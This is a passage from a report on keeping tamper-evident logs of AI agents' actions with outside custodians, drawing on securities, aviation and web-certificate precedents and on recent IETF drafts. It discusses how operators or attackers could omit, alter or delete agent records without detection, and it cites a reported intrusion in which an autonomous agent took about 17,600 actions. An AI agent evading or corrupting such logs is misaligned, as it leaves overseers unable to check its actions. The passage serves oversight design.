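But attestation shows only which code ran, and approved code can still keep bad records. SWE-agent lost tool calls when the researchers ran it as released, so an attested copy would lose them too, and each incomplete log would carry a valid signature. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite a safety package that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off, a problem that confirming the package's identity would not have revealed.

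Attestation can provide some evidence that a log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, using it for the gateway that passes on an agent's tool calls. An outsider could then confirm that the gateway was running software that records every call, instead of trusting the operator not to have disabled the recording. This would make the log harder, but not impossible, to bypass.

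The hardware can also fail. Researchers have found ways to extract secrets from protected areas by measuring side effects such as timing, and someone who obtained the hardware's signing key could forge its reports. Anyone who relies on the hardware for grade 3 has to trust its manufacturer. A mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output could also achieve grade 3, but Ghanem and Al-Bander say this is not yet practical for the largest models.

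#### Stating what a log covers

The scale measures only who could have falsified a record. It doesn't measure whether the record is complete, as Certisyn, a company that sells verification services, found when it applied the scale to its own system, which takes digests of public web pages. The system stopped reading each page at 8,388,608 bytes, so for 74 addresses it had apparently taken a digest of only the beginning of a longer page. Such a digest is correct, and an outsider could witness it or a processor could attest to it, but it is evidence about only part of the page.

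In response, Ghanem and Al-Bander added a separate statement of scope, which should accompany every record that an auditor relies on. It covers whether the recording finished, what set of events it came from, and what it left out and why. They kept this apart from the grade because a log's completeness and its resistance to tampering can vary independently. An incomplete log, for example, may be almost impossible to alter.

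A statement of scope is also a claim by whoever writes it, so it needs checking too, but it gives an outsider something definite to test. The hotel might state that its log covers every tool call in March except those the harness rejected. An investigator would then know to look elsewhere for the £2,400 refund request. If the hotel instead stated that nothing was missing, the model developer's copy of that request would disprove that.

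## Which industries already leave records with outsiders?

A checkpoint or a second copy protects a log only if someone outside the company holds it. Three industries already involve outsiders in their records, each in a different way. American securities brokers had to give a third party the means to retrieve their records, airlines hand over cockpit recorders after an accident, and companies that issue the certificates that secure websites enter those certificates in public logs.

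| | Brokers' records | Cockpit voice recordings | Web certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the record | The broker, or a storage company it hires | The airline until an accident, then the safety investigator | The operators of at least two public logs |
| Who can demand it | Securities regulators | The investigator, and courts in limited cases | Nobody needs to, because it is public |
| What the public sees | Normally nothing | The relevant parts of a transcript | Everything |
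| Who pays | The broker | The airline for the recorder, taxpayers for the investigation | The log operators, while website owners run or buy their own monitoring |

### A third party with access to brokers' records

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, requires brokers to keep records of their business, many for three years. From 1997, its Rule 17a-4 let brokers keep these records electronically on several conditions, which the SEC (2022) described when it relaxed them. A broker had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase, which then usually meant optical disks. It also had to hire a third party that could access and download its electronic records.

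The third party filed a written promise with the body that examines the broker, usually FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory organisation. If an examiner asked for a list of one day's trades and the broker failed to produce it in readable form, the examiner could give the broker reasonable notice and then turn to the third party, which had promised to download the list instead.

This arrangement gave the third party access to the records, but the broker kept custody of them and also chose and paid the third party. Even so, the third party had made its promise to regulators, whereas Axon answers to the police forces whose footage it stores. The third party was obliged to download a record only if someone supplied the right disk, so a broker could have defeated the arrangement by destroying the disk.

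It's unclear how often a third party had to step in. NCC Group, a technology company, supported the requirement and told the SEC that it gave brokers "a clear incentive for full cooperation", because refusing would achieve little.

#### What the SEC changed in 2022

The SEC first proposed to replace the third party with a senior officer of the broker. Industry commenters had called the requirement outdated and said giving an outsider access to client data exposed firms to leaks and cyberattacks. Other commenters defended it, including 17a-4 LLC, which provides the service and so had a commercial interest in keeping the requirement. The final rule lets each broker choose between a third party and one of its executives, who can appoint two deputies and three technical specialists.

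Relying on an executive to provide records keeps client data inside the firm, but does little to help a regulator if the firm decides to withhold them. The SEC considered requiring a second executive in case the first was "unable or unwilling" to obtain the records, though both would have worked for the broker. It decided against this, partly because of the cost.

The 2022 amendments also let brokers use an audit trail in place of unerasable storage. The system must record each change or deletion, when it happened and, where relevant, who made it, and be able to recreate the original. Many brokers had been running one system for business and another only to satisfy the rule. Examiners usually asked for records from the business system, which was easier to search, and turned to the unerasable copy when they suspected alteration. According to an industry petition, an unerasable system would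 cost a large broker $10 million, plus $1.2 million a year. The SEC estimated that an audit trail would cost a tenth of that.

The SEC intended the two options to give equal protection. They plausibly do against an employee who edits a record, but less so against a company that controls the whole system and could also alter the audit trail. The rule does not require brokers to leave checkpoints with anyone outside the firm.

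Some commenters wanted a looser rule requiring only "appropriate systems and controls", as the American derivatives regulator does. The SEC refused because it wanted examiners to be able to test whether a system can produce the original version of a changed record. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act contains no comparable test.

#### When the storage company is the problem

Storing records with outside companies has also caused problems. In the 1970s the SEC found that records were not always available when a broker or its record-keeping company was in financial trouble. A record-keeper might, for example, refuse to hand them over until the broker paid its bills. Since 1977, companies that hold brokers' records have therefore had to promise regulators access. FINRA later found contracts that let vendors delete records if the broker didn't pay its fees. The SEC said such terms were inconsistent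 with the rule, and that the broker would be in breach if the vendor deleted anything too early.

Many cloud companies that stored brokers' records could not promise to produce them for regulators, because only the broker could decrypt the files. Since January 2023 they have been able to make a narrower promise not to block regulators and to give them technical help. Similarly, a company could preserve encrypted agent logs, but an investigator would need the operator's key to read them.

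Brokers have also failed to capture records. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million and admitted that employees had discussed business on personal phones, in messages the firm had not preserved. A third party with access to the firm's storage could not have retrieved those messages.

An agent's log, like a broker's records, is private, useful for daily business and largely written by software. The SEC reworded its audit-trail requirement to clarify that it covers changes made automatically as well as by people. But the SEC had only about 3,500 registered brokers to oversee at the end of 2021, and its rules list the records they must make. No regulator has a list of the hotels that use booking agents, or has told them what to record. The audit trail also covers only the final records that the rules require, not drafts. A similar rule for agents might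 preserve the hotel's daily list of refunds but not the £2,400 request that its harness rejected.

### Cockpit recordings after an accident

An airliner carries one recorder for cockpit audio and another for flight data. The airline pays for both, but after an accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes them. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, so it has less reason than the aviation regulator to hide a failure of regulation. It can issue subpoenas, and anyone who knowingly conceals or withholds part of a crashed aircraft without authority can go to prison for up to ten years.

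Investigators can listen to the whole cockpit voice recording, but under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* the NTSB may not publish any of the audio. It must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or, if it doesn't hold one, when it releases most of its other factual reports. Staff who release a recording or transcript early or without permission face discipline, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019).

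A lawsuit does not automatically give the parties access to the recording either. Under the U.S. Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts*, a party generally cannot use discovery to obtain parts of a transcript that the NTSB has not published. A judge can make an exception after reviewing the material privately, if a fair trial requires it.

The NTSB therefore chooses excerpts, as the NYPD did with the Richards video. Unlike the NYPD, the NTSB took no part in the recorded events, and the law requires it to publish what is relevant to the accident, even if that embarrasses the airline.

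#### Why pilots accepted the recorder

A cockpit microphone picks up private conversation and, in a fatal crash, the crew's last words. Pilots had reason to fear that airlines would use recordings to discipline them and that broadcasters would play the recordings. Limits on what is kept and how it is used reduce both risks. The recorder runs in a loop, so the sound of a routine flight is normally recorded over without anyone listening to it. Federal rules also stop the aviation regulator from using a cockpit recording to fine pilots or take away their licences.

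American airliners had carried voice recorders since the 1960s, but the U.S. Code shows that Congress did not ban publishing the audio until 1982, so the ban cannot explain why pilots accepted the first recorders. The recording loop and the limits on punishment probably mattered more at first, and pilots had little choice once regulators required the equipment. Legal protection does not always win pilots' support, since their largest American union has long opposed cockpit cameras even though the same law bars the NTSB from publishing the video.

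Cockpit voice recorders record over old audio, which protects pilots' privacy but can also destroy evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The crew landed safely, but the voice recorder kept only the last two hours of audio, and nobody stopped it before it recorded over the accident. Congress has since required recorders that keep 25 hours.

#### What would carry over to agents

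The aviation arrangement suggests a way to limit intrusion. An operator could keep its agent's log during ordinary work but be required to give it to an investigator after a serious incident. Nobody outside would then read hotel guests' routine messages. An agent does not have to agree to be recorded, but guests and staff have privacy interests much like those of a flight crew.

Companies' trade secrets would need protection too. When Anthropic let METR study its internal research, Anthropic decided which evidence to redact. In an aviation investigation, the NTSB decides what to withhold. The U.S. Code lets it publish trade secrets to protect health and safety, but it must first give the company notice and a chance to comment, unless the delay would be dangerous.

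Agent logs lack several things that make this arrangement work. A plane crash is hard to hide, but a mistaken refund may go unnoticed for months, so someone would have to define which incidents require a handover. A flight crew cannot edit the sealed recorder, but the hotel could rewrite a text file before the investigator arrived unless it had already left checkpoints elsewhere. No agency has the NTSB's powers over AI agents in general.

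### Public logs of web certificates

When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks the site's certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. Any of several hundred authorities can vouch for any site, so an attacker who breaks into one of them can impersonate Google or a bank.

Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* recounts that in August 2011 an attacker used a fraudulent certificate from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to intercept traffic from people in Iran. DigiNotar had known about the break-in to its systems for more than a month. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar's records were incomplete. Browsers stopped trusting the company, and it went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government had also relied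 on its certificates, and people in the Netherlands temporarily could not buy or sell cars.

Laurie and colleagues at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system that puts certificates in public logs. According to the project's timeline, Google launched the first log in March 2013, and DigiCert, an American certificate authority, launched the first one outside Google that September.

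Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends it to a log and gets back a signed receipt, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a set time. The authority normally puts the receipts inside the certificate. Google's Chrome browser requires them for all publicly trusted certificates issued after 30 April 2018, according to Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* page. Under Chrome's current policy, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs receipts from two logs, and one valid for longer needs three. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Chrome refuses the connection if a certificate doesn't meet these requirements.

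No law requires any of this. An authority may issue an unlogged certificate, but website owners have little use for one that a major browser rejects.

#### Who reads the logs?

Anyone can search the logs for certificates in a website's name and use the logs' Merkle trees to check that an operator has not removed or changed an entry. In 2015 Google's monitoring of the logs found a certificate for google.com that Google had not authorised, issued by Symantec, then a major authority. According to SSLMate, a company that monitors certificates, Symantec had been wilfully ignoring industry rules. Google first required Symantec to log all its certificates, and after further violations every major platform stopped trusting Symantec.

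A public record can also go unread. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare and hosts a service millions of devices use to look up websites. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) found no evidence that anyone had misused them, and Fina said it had issued them by mistake during internal tests.

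Cloudflare runs a public log and sells a monitoring service, so it was unusually well placed to notice. But its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had not switched them on for every site it owned. There were also too many routine alerts for staff to review. Cloudflare later filtered out the certificates it had issued itself, according to its *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*. Anyone monitoring agent logs would probably also have to sort through a large number of harmless entries.

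The discovery also depended on luck. Unlike browsers, most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service do not require proof that a certificate was logged. If Fina had not logged the certificates, nobody would have found them this way.

#### When a log operator fails

Chrome deals with unreliable log operators by requiring several receipts for each certificate and removing logs that break its rules. In May 2020 an attacker got into a DigiCert server and gained access to the key that one of the company's logs used to sign receipts. Anyone with that key could have signed a receipt for a certificate that was not in the log. DigiCert's announcement, *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020), said the attacker did not seem to have noticed the key. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) explained that Chrome's policy assumes any log might fail because Chrome cannot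 tell an accident from deliberate misconduct.

Chrome "retires" a failed log. Receipts from before the retirement still count towards the required number, but at least one receipt must come from a log in good standing, so most certificates still work after one log fails. Gable (2023), in *"At least one SCT from non-Retired log" requirement*, considered what happens if two fail. Suppose an authority picks two logs at random from eight for each certificate. There are 28 possible pairs, so if Chrome retires two logs, one certificate in 28 (about 3.6%) loses both and stops working in Chrome.

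This is a realistic risk. In March 2025, Chrome's checks found that two DigiCert logs were missing many certificates that DigiCert had promised to include, according to *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025). Chrome retired both logs in April. *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced the retirement of another in July after errors that DigiCert could not repair. Bringing in a replacement log takes about 100 days, according to *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025), a discussion among the engineers involved.

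Those who deposit records can make mistakes too. In 2023 a log called Sabre briefly returned receipts signed with the wrong key. SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023) found that 12 of the 35 certificate authorities then using Sabre issued certificates without checking the signatures, and browsers rejected those certificates. A hotel that left checkpoints with an insurer would similarly need to check that the insurer's receipts were valid, preferably before a dispute arose.

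#### How independent are the operators?

DigiCert issues certificates and also runs logs, so one of the monitored parties helps keep the record. Requiring receipts from two operators reduces this problem but does not remove it. Hardenize's *certificate transparency sct auditing* points out that an authority and two log operators could in theory agree to produce valid receipts for a certificate they never publish, and that the scheme would need fewer conspirators if the authority ran one of the logs. Courts or governments might also compel several operators in the same country to cooperate.

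Google has considerable power over the system. Until 2022, Chrome required at least one receipt to come from a log that Google ran. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced that Chrome would instead require receipts from two separate operators. Under Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, the Chrome team can still remove any log at any time and for any reason. That power makes enforcement quick, but it also lets one company decide which outsiders can hold the records.

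Like certificate logs, agent logs could be kept by several independent operators, so that no single one could erase the record or bring the system down. But websites show their certificates to every visitor, whereas an agent's log may contain a guest's complaint or bank details, so only digests of it could safely be public. A digest would show that the hotel had changed an entry, but outsiders could not search it for mistakes the way Google searched certificate logs for its own name.

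Agent logs also lack a gatekeeper like the browser. Browsers reject certificates without receipts, which gives the authority a reason to log each certificate beforehand. The hotel's payment company, however, will send the refund whether or not anyone has logged it.

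## Who could hold agent logs, and what would it cost?

Since 2024, researchers and companies have proposed several ways to let outsiders check what an agent did. The proposals differ mainly in what the operator shares. In some, the operator sends an outsider only a digest, and in one it sends a description of each important action, but none requires it to share its full log. At least two of the people behind these proposals hope to sell the outside service they call for.

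### A custodian for important actions

Emirdag (2026) makes the most direct case for outside custody in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Emirdag submitted it as an individual in April 2026, and the IETF has not adopted it. Its six-month term ended on 15 October.

Under this draft, the operator writes and signs a record of each "material action" and sends it to an independent "evidence custodian". Material actions include moving money, changing a contract, reading legally protected data and making decisions that affect someone's rights. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. It checks that each record continues the hash chain, has the next number in the sequence and is no more than five minutes old. It then adds the record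 to a store that allows no edits or deletions, and sends back a signed receipt.

The record of the hotel's £240 refund would list the hotel, the agent, the type of action, the time and the tools used. It would contain digests of the guest's message and the agent's output, but not their text. The hotel could optionally add a readable summary and a payment reference, but the format has no field for the amount or the recipient. If the hotel deleted its own log, the custodian could show that the agent had made a refund at 09:16, but perhaps not which Ward received it.

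The numbering exposes a missing record only if the hotel's software gave that record a number. If the software never captured an action, the next action it captures takes the next number, leaving no gap. Emirdag argues that gaps and odd timings would reveal suppressed records even if an attacker had taken over the capturing software, but a careful attacker would leave neither.

Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, would benefit if regulators or customers came to expect outside custody. *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (Emirdag, 2026) lets anyone use the record format for free, but VERIDIC's own storage system stays proprietary. Other companies may offer competing storage systems. VERIDIC controls changes to the format until a neutral committee takes over.

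### Independent of the agent or of the operator?

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another individual draft, deals mainly with who writes the record. Raza Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted the first version in March 2026 and revised it in August. The draft sorts agents into five trust levels by how well others can verify their identity. Agents at the two lowest levels may write their own logs. At the higher levels, a separate component should write the log, such as a gateway that receives each request before passing it on.

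Sharif argues that a separate component "has no incentive to omit or alter records". That is reasonable if an outside company runs the component. But the draft requires only that the component be independent of the agent, so a gateway run by the hotel would qualify, and the hotel may well want to omit some records.

Sharif's draft does not require the operator to hand anything over. It recommends storing one digest per session in a separate system that accepts only additions, and getting timestamps from an outside authority at the higher trust levels. The records contain digests instead of raw inputs and outputs. They can show that a rule blocked a request, and why, so they could cover the £2,400 refund that the hotel's harness rejected. Emirdag's custodian would probably never learn of that request, because no money moved.

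*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which came before both drafts, assesses three ways to learn more about deployed agents: labels that identify them to others, real-time monitoring and activity logs. A summary of the paper from GovAI, the research centre where Chan works, describes these as steps for the companies that run agents for users, which leaves the logs with those companies.

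Chan and colleagues also wrote that the company running an agent can in principle see everything the agent receives and produces, while the provider of a tool sees only what concerns its own service. An airline, for example, would see which ticket an agent bought on its booking site but not what the user had asked for. Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption of any of these measures, because their effects on privacy and the concentration of power needed more study.

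### Selling an outside witness

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a free software package by Brian Kuan that keeps a hash-chained log of an agent's actions. The operator keeps the log. An outside "witness" periodically receives "a count and a head hash, nothing else", according to the project's page, *halo record*. The head hash is the latest digest in the chain. Anyone can run a witness, and Kuan plans to fund the project by hosting one.

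The stored count would expose a later deletion, but like the numbering in Emirdag's draft, it cannot reveal an action that the software never recorded. The witness therefore cannot prove that a log is complete, although the project presents it as a way to do so.

Kuan told Help Net Security that companies selling agents volunteer for this "because it closes deals", since a customer's security team can test the log instead of taking the seller's word. Most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. Kuan also said insurers were starting to ask about such logs and that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, now requires them to be tamper-evident.

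The April 2026 text of AIUC-1, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, was weaker than that. It required logging but listed tamper-evidence as a supplemental measure that a company "may include". The standard has changed since, so Kuan may be describing a stricter version. Under the April text, the operator keeps the log, and the typical evidence for the auditor is a screenshot of the storage settings. AIUC-1 is voluntary, but Drata, which sells compliance software, says in its announcement *New Framework Support* (2026) that companies can pair the standard with AI insurance. An insurer could then require its customers to meet it.

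### Digests on a public blockchain

Bindschaedler and colleagues, at research institutes in Germany and Austria, propose publishing digests on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers copy and no single party can easily rewrite. For each batch of events, their Agent Flight Recorder publishes a 32-byte digest, a link to the previous digest, the batch number, the time and the recorder's address. The operator keeps the events themselves, encrypted.

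Each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can get just those three keys, read the events and check them against the blockchain. But the operator holds the master key and the encrypted files, so it can refuse to help or delete everything, leaving the auditor with proof only that a log had existed.

Bindschaedler and colleagues don't recommend a blockchain for every dispute. If two companies already trust the same auditor or timestamping service, using it may be cheaper and simpler. A public ledger is more useful when the parties never agreed on a neutral witness, as with a hotel and its guests.

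### Seven possible custodians

The table compares seven candidates for holding the hotel's log, assuming that no new law gives them extra powers.

| Custodian | Independent of the operator? | Sees events as they happen? | Can compel disclosure? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Yes, unless the operator is also a government body | No, unless operators send it records | Yes, within its legal remit | Taxpayers or a levy on the industry |
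| Accident investigator | Yes | No, it arrives afterwards | Only where a law covers the accident | Taxpayers |
| Court-supervised escrow | Yes | Only from the date of the court order | Yes, through the court | The parties to the case |
| Insurer | Partly | Only if the policy requires a live feed | It can refuse cover or a claim | The operator, through its premium |
| Auditor | Partly, because the operator usually chooses and pays it | No, it usually checks later | It can refuse to approve the accounts or certificate | The operator |
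| Cloud host or gateway | No, because the operator is its customer | A gateway does, for traffic that passes through it | No | The operator |
| The customer | Yes, but it has its own interest in the dispute | Only its own transactions | Only by contract or lawsuit | The operator makes the copy, the customer keeps it |

The candidates with the most power to demand logs usually have the least access to them when the agent acts. A regulator can demand a log, but the operator may already have deleted it. Escrow, in which a neutral party holds the logs and releases them on set conditions, has the same problem if a court orders it only after a lawsuit begins. An operator could agree by contract to put its logs in escrow before any lawsuit and let a court decide when to release them.

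A gateway could catch omissions as they happen, as the outside ledger did in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, but the hotel can change the gateway's settings or switch to another company. A contract could stop the gateway company from deleting records at the hotel's request, if the hotel were willing to sign it.

An insurer's interest in the log depends on the situation. Before selling the hotel a policy, it wants an honest log because it may have to pay for the agent's mistakes. After a claim, it may want to show that the hotel broke the policy's terms. But when a guest sues the hotel, the insurer may have to pay if the guest wins, so both companies would benefit from keeping a damaging log private.

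Customers already hold some evidence, such as emails and bank statements. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI proposal to give users a ledger of what an agent did for them. Another individual submission, the IETF draft *AIVS* (2026), packages the log of a whole session into one file that anyone can check without contacting a server or authority. The file is easy to pass on, but the operator could later produce a different valid one, so the customer needs a copy straight away. The hotel also couldn't send one Ward the log of a whole session that included the other Ward's booking.

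### Privacy and the ChatGPT logs

In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs for the *New York Times* copyright case. The order shows how hard it is to keep evidence while protecting privacy. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. The *Times* and other news organisations argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete those chats.

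The order covered the free version of ChatGPT and most paid ones, but not the Enterprise plan for large businesses, or the accounts of companies with an agreement that OpenAI would retain none of their data. Some users asked to join the case to object, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused.

OpenAI kept custody of the preserved chats throughout. It said it stored them separately and let only a small legal and security team open them. After its duty to save new chats ended, it still had to keep much of what it had already saved.

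The parties later disputed who could read the chats. The news organisations had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

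The news organisations had good reason not to rely on a search run by the company they were suing. But removing names does not make a chat anonymous if the user describes their illness, employer and home town. A court order limiting who could read the sample reduced the risk of users being identified but did not eliminate it. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so the logs had not stayed private even though the company held them itself. An outside custodian would still add another copy, which a court could order that custodian to produce.

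#### Sending only digests

If the custodian holds only digests, it has no conversations to leak or hand over, but nobody can recover a deleted log from them. If the hotel erased the refund log, an investigator could not find out how many bookings the search had found or what the manager had seen. Digests are most useful when the operator still has the log, or when a court is willing to hold its disappearance against the operator.

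Digests of short text can also reveal the original. A British mobile number is 07 followed by nine digits, so there are a billion combinations. Someone with a modern graphics card could calculate the SHA-256 digest of every one within seconds and see which matches. This matters for Emirdag's draft, which keeps a plain SHA-256 digest of each value the operator removes for privacy. Adding a long random number to the value before calculating the digest prevents this guessing if the operator keeps the number secret. The operator would still need to be able to produce the number for an investigator.

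#### Short retention unless something goes wrong

A custodian could instead hold full logs for a short time, such as 30 days, and keep them longer only after an incident, much as a cockpit voice recorder records over old audio until there is an accident. The custodian would then delete most guests' messages on schedule.

This works well for a guest who complains within minutes, but not for one who notices the missing £240 on a card statement six weeks later, or for a job applicant who suspects months afterwards that an agent rejected them unfairly. The parties also have to decide who can stop the deletion. If only the operator can, it can let the 30 days run out, but if anyone can, many complaints could turn short retention into long retention, as the court order did for ChatGPT.

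Permanent storage can conflict with European data protection law, which often gives people a right to have their data erased. Emirdag's draft leaves erasure to the custodian but also forbids the custodian to delete any record. Sharif's draft replaces an erased record with a marker that keeps the old digest, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. An investigator can see that the operator removed something and the stated reason, but cannot read the erased record.

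### Trade secrets and split keys

A full log can expose the operator's prices, customers, and instructions to the agent, as well as the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder, partly because some model companies may forbid customers to log it. In the hotel case, the log would then lack the model's explanation of why it picked one Ward over the other. An investigator would want to see that explanation, even though it might be inaccurate.

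The custodian could hold an encrypted copy of the log that it cannot open alone. Unlike a digest, this copy would preserve the log's contents if the operator deleted the original. Who holds the key matters, because an operator with the only key could make the copy unreadable by destroying it.

Cryptographers can split a key so that any two of three people can rebuild it. Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979, based on the fact that two points determine a straight line. If the key is 42, for example, the hotel's software could draw the line y = 42 + 7x and give each holder a different point on it.

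| Holder | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1 | 49 |
| Custodian | 2 | 56 |
| Court-appointed lawyer | 3 | 63 |

The custodian and the lawyer can see that y rises by 7 for each step in x. Working back from 56, they get 49 at x = 1 and the key, 42, at x = 0. One point alone does not determine the line. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of clock arithmetic, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

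With this arrangement, the hotel cannot block an investigation and the custodian cannot read guests' messages out of curiosity. But access becomes slower, two holders can conspire to open the log, and the loss of two shares makes it unreadable. The custodian also can't tell whether the encrypted file contains a real log or nonsense. To check, it would have to open a few random entries from time to time and read some private material.

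Separate keys for each event limit how much such a check exposes. In the Agent Flight Recorder, however, the keys for a whole batch come from one batch key. If a court forces the operator to hand over that key, the recipient can read the whole batch. At 100 events per batch and 200 events a day, a batch covers half a day of the hotel's correspondence.

### One large store is a target

A single break-in at a custodian serving thousands of operators could expose all their customers. Bengio and colleagues note that Google treats logs as a target for attackers in their own right, because they can contain users' messages and sensitive details of tool calls. Operators' own copies already carry this risk, but a break-in at one operator would expose only that operator's customers.

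Encrypting the logs helps if a thief doesn't also get the keys. Spreading logs across several custodians reduces the damage from one breach, but it leaves more organisations to protect and check. A small custodian may also have weaker security than a large cloud company.

Even a store that holds no messages can leak business information. Emirdag warns that the number and timing of records reveal how busy an agent is. A competitor could learn how many refunds a hotel makes, and when. If the recorder publishes a digest to a public blockchain after every 100 events, anyone can estimate the hotel's activity from the time between digests. Publishing at fixed times avoids this.

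### Volume and cost

Most operators could store the records for very little money. The hotel's agent records about 200 events a day, or 73,000 a year. At the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, a year's records would take up about 37 megabytes. If full messages and tool results raised the average to 20 kilobytes per event, the total would be about 1.5 gigabytes, which costs less than a dollar a year to store at ordinary cloud prices.

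Publishing digests can also be cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated a fee of about a fifth of a cent per digest on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, a major blockchain. At one digest an hour, the hotel would pay about $20 a year. On Ethereum's main network, where each digest would cost about $6.89, it would pay around $60,000 a year. These fees vary with demand and with the price of Ethereum's currency.

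The larger costs are likely to be staff, security, legal advice and changes to existing software. A hotel would probably pay for these through a subscription, but the custodian would still have to answer requests, check identities, remove other guests' details and defend its decisions in court.

Reading the logs takes time too. Kuan told Help Net Security about a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said that an autonomous agent had taken about 17,600 actions over five days, and that investigators could retrieve only some of its logs. Reviewing one action a minute, a person would need about 37 eight-hour days to read them all. AI models can read faster, but those that Dai and colleagues tested missed many careful alterations.

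#### Keeping full logs only for important actions

An operator could reduce the volume by sending full logs only for actions with serious consequences, which would include a refund but not an unsent draft email. This protects more privacy than sending everything and gives an investigator readable evidence about the actions most likely to cause harm.

Sending only the important actions also leaves out the events that explain a mistake. The refund went wrong because an earlier search returned two bookings and the agent picked one. A custodian that received only the payment would have no record of that search or choice. The operator would also need to send the steps leading up to each important action, and its software would have to identify where those steps began.

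What gets logged also depends on how an important action is defined. Emirdag's list includes access to legally protected data, and guests' names and messages are personal data under European law. A broad reading of the list would cover nearly everything a booking agent does, so the filter would save little, but under a narrower one the operator could leave out the searches. The rejected £2,400 request could fall outside either reading, even though it might be the best early warning that something was wrong with the agent.

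### Who keeps the custodian honest?

An operator that chooses and pays its custodian can switch to another, so a custodian that reports every late checkpoint and resists every request for deletion may lose customers to a less strict competitor. Emirdag requires that the custodian have no financial interest in the agent's behaviour, but a custodian that meets this requirement may still have a financial interest in keeping the operator as a customer.

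Paying the custodian through a levy on all operators would weaken that link, but someone would have to collect the money and assign the custodians. Public funding would also work for a private hotel, but less well when the operator is a government agency. Minnesota ran into this problem when federal agencies held the evidence about shootings by federal officers.

Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and a custodian working together could invent, suppress or change records, and calls this the fundamental limitation of any two-party system. Receipts provide some protection, because if the custodian later changes the chain, anyone who kept an earlier receipt can show that it no longer matches the chain. The hotel could attach the receipt for each refund to the guest's confirmation email, which would create thousands of copies that neither company controls. Guests would only need to keep the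 email. But a guest whose refund never entered the log would have no receipt to compare.
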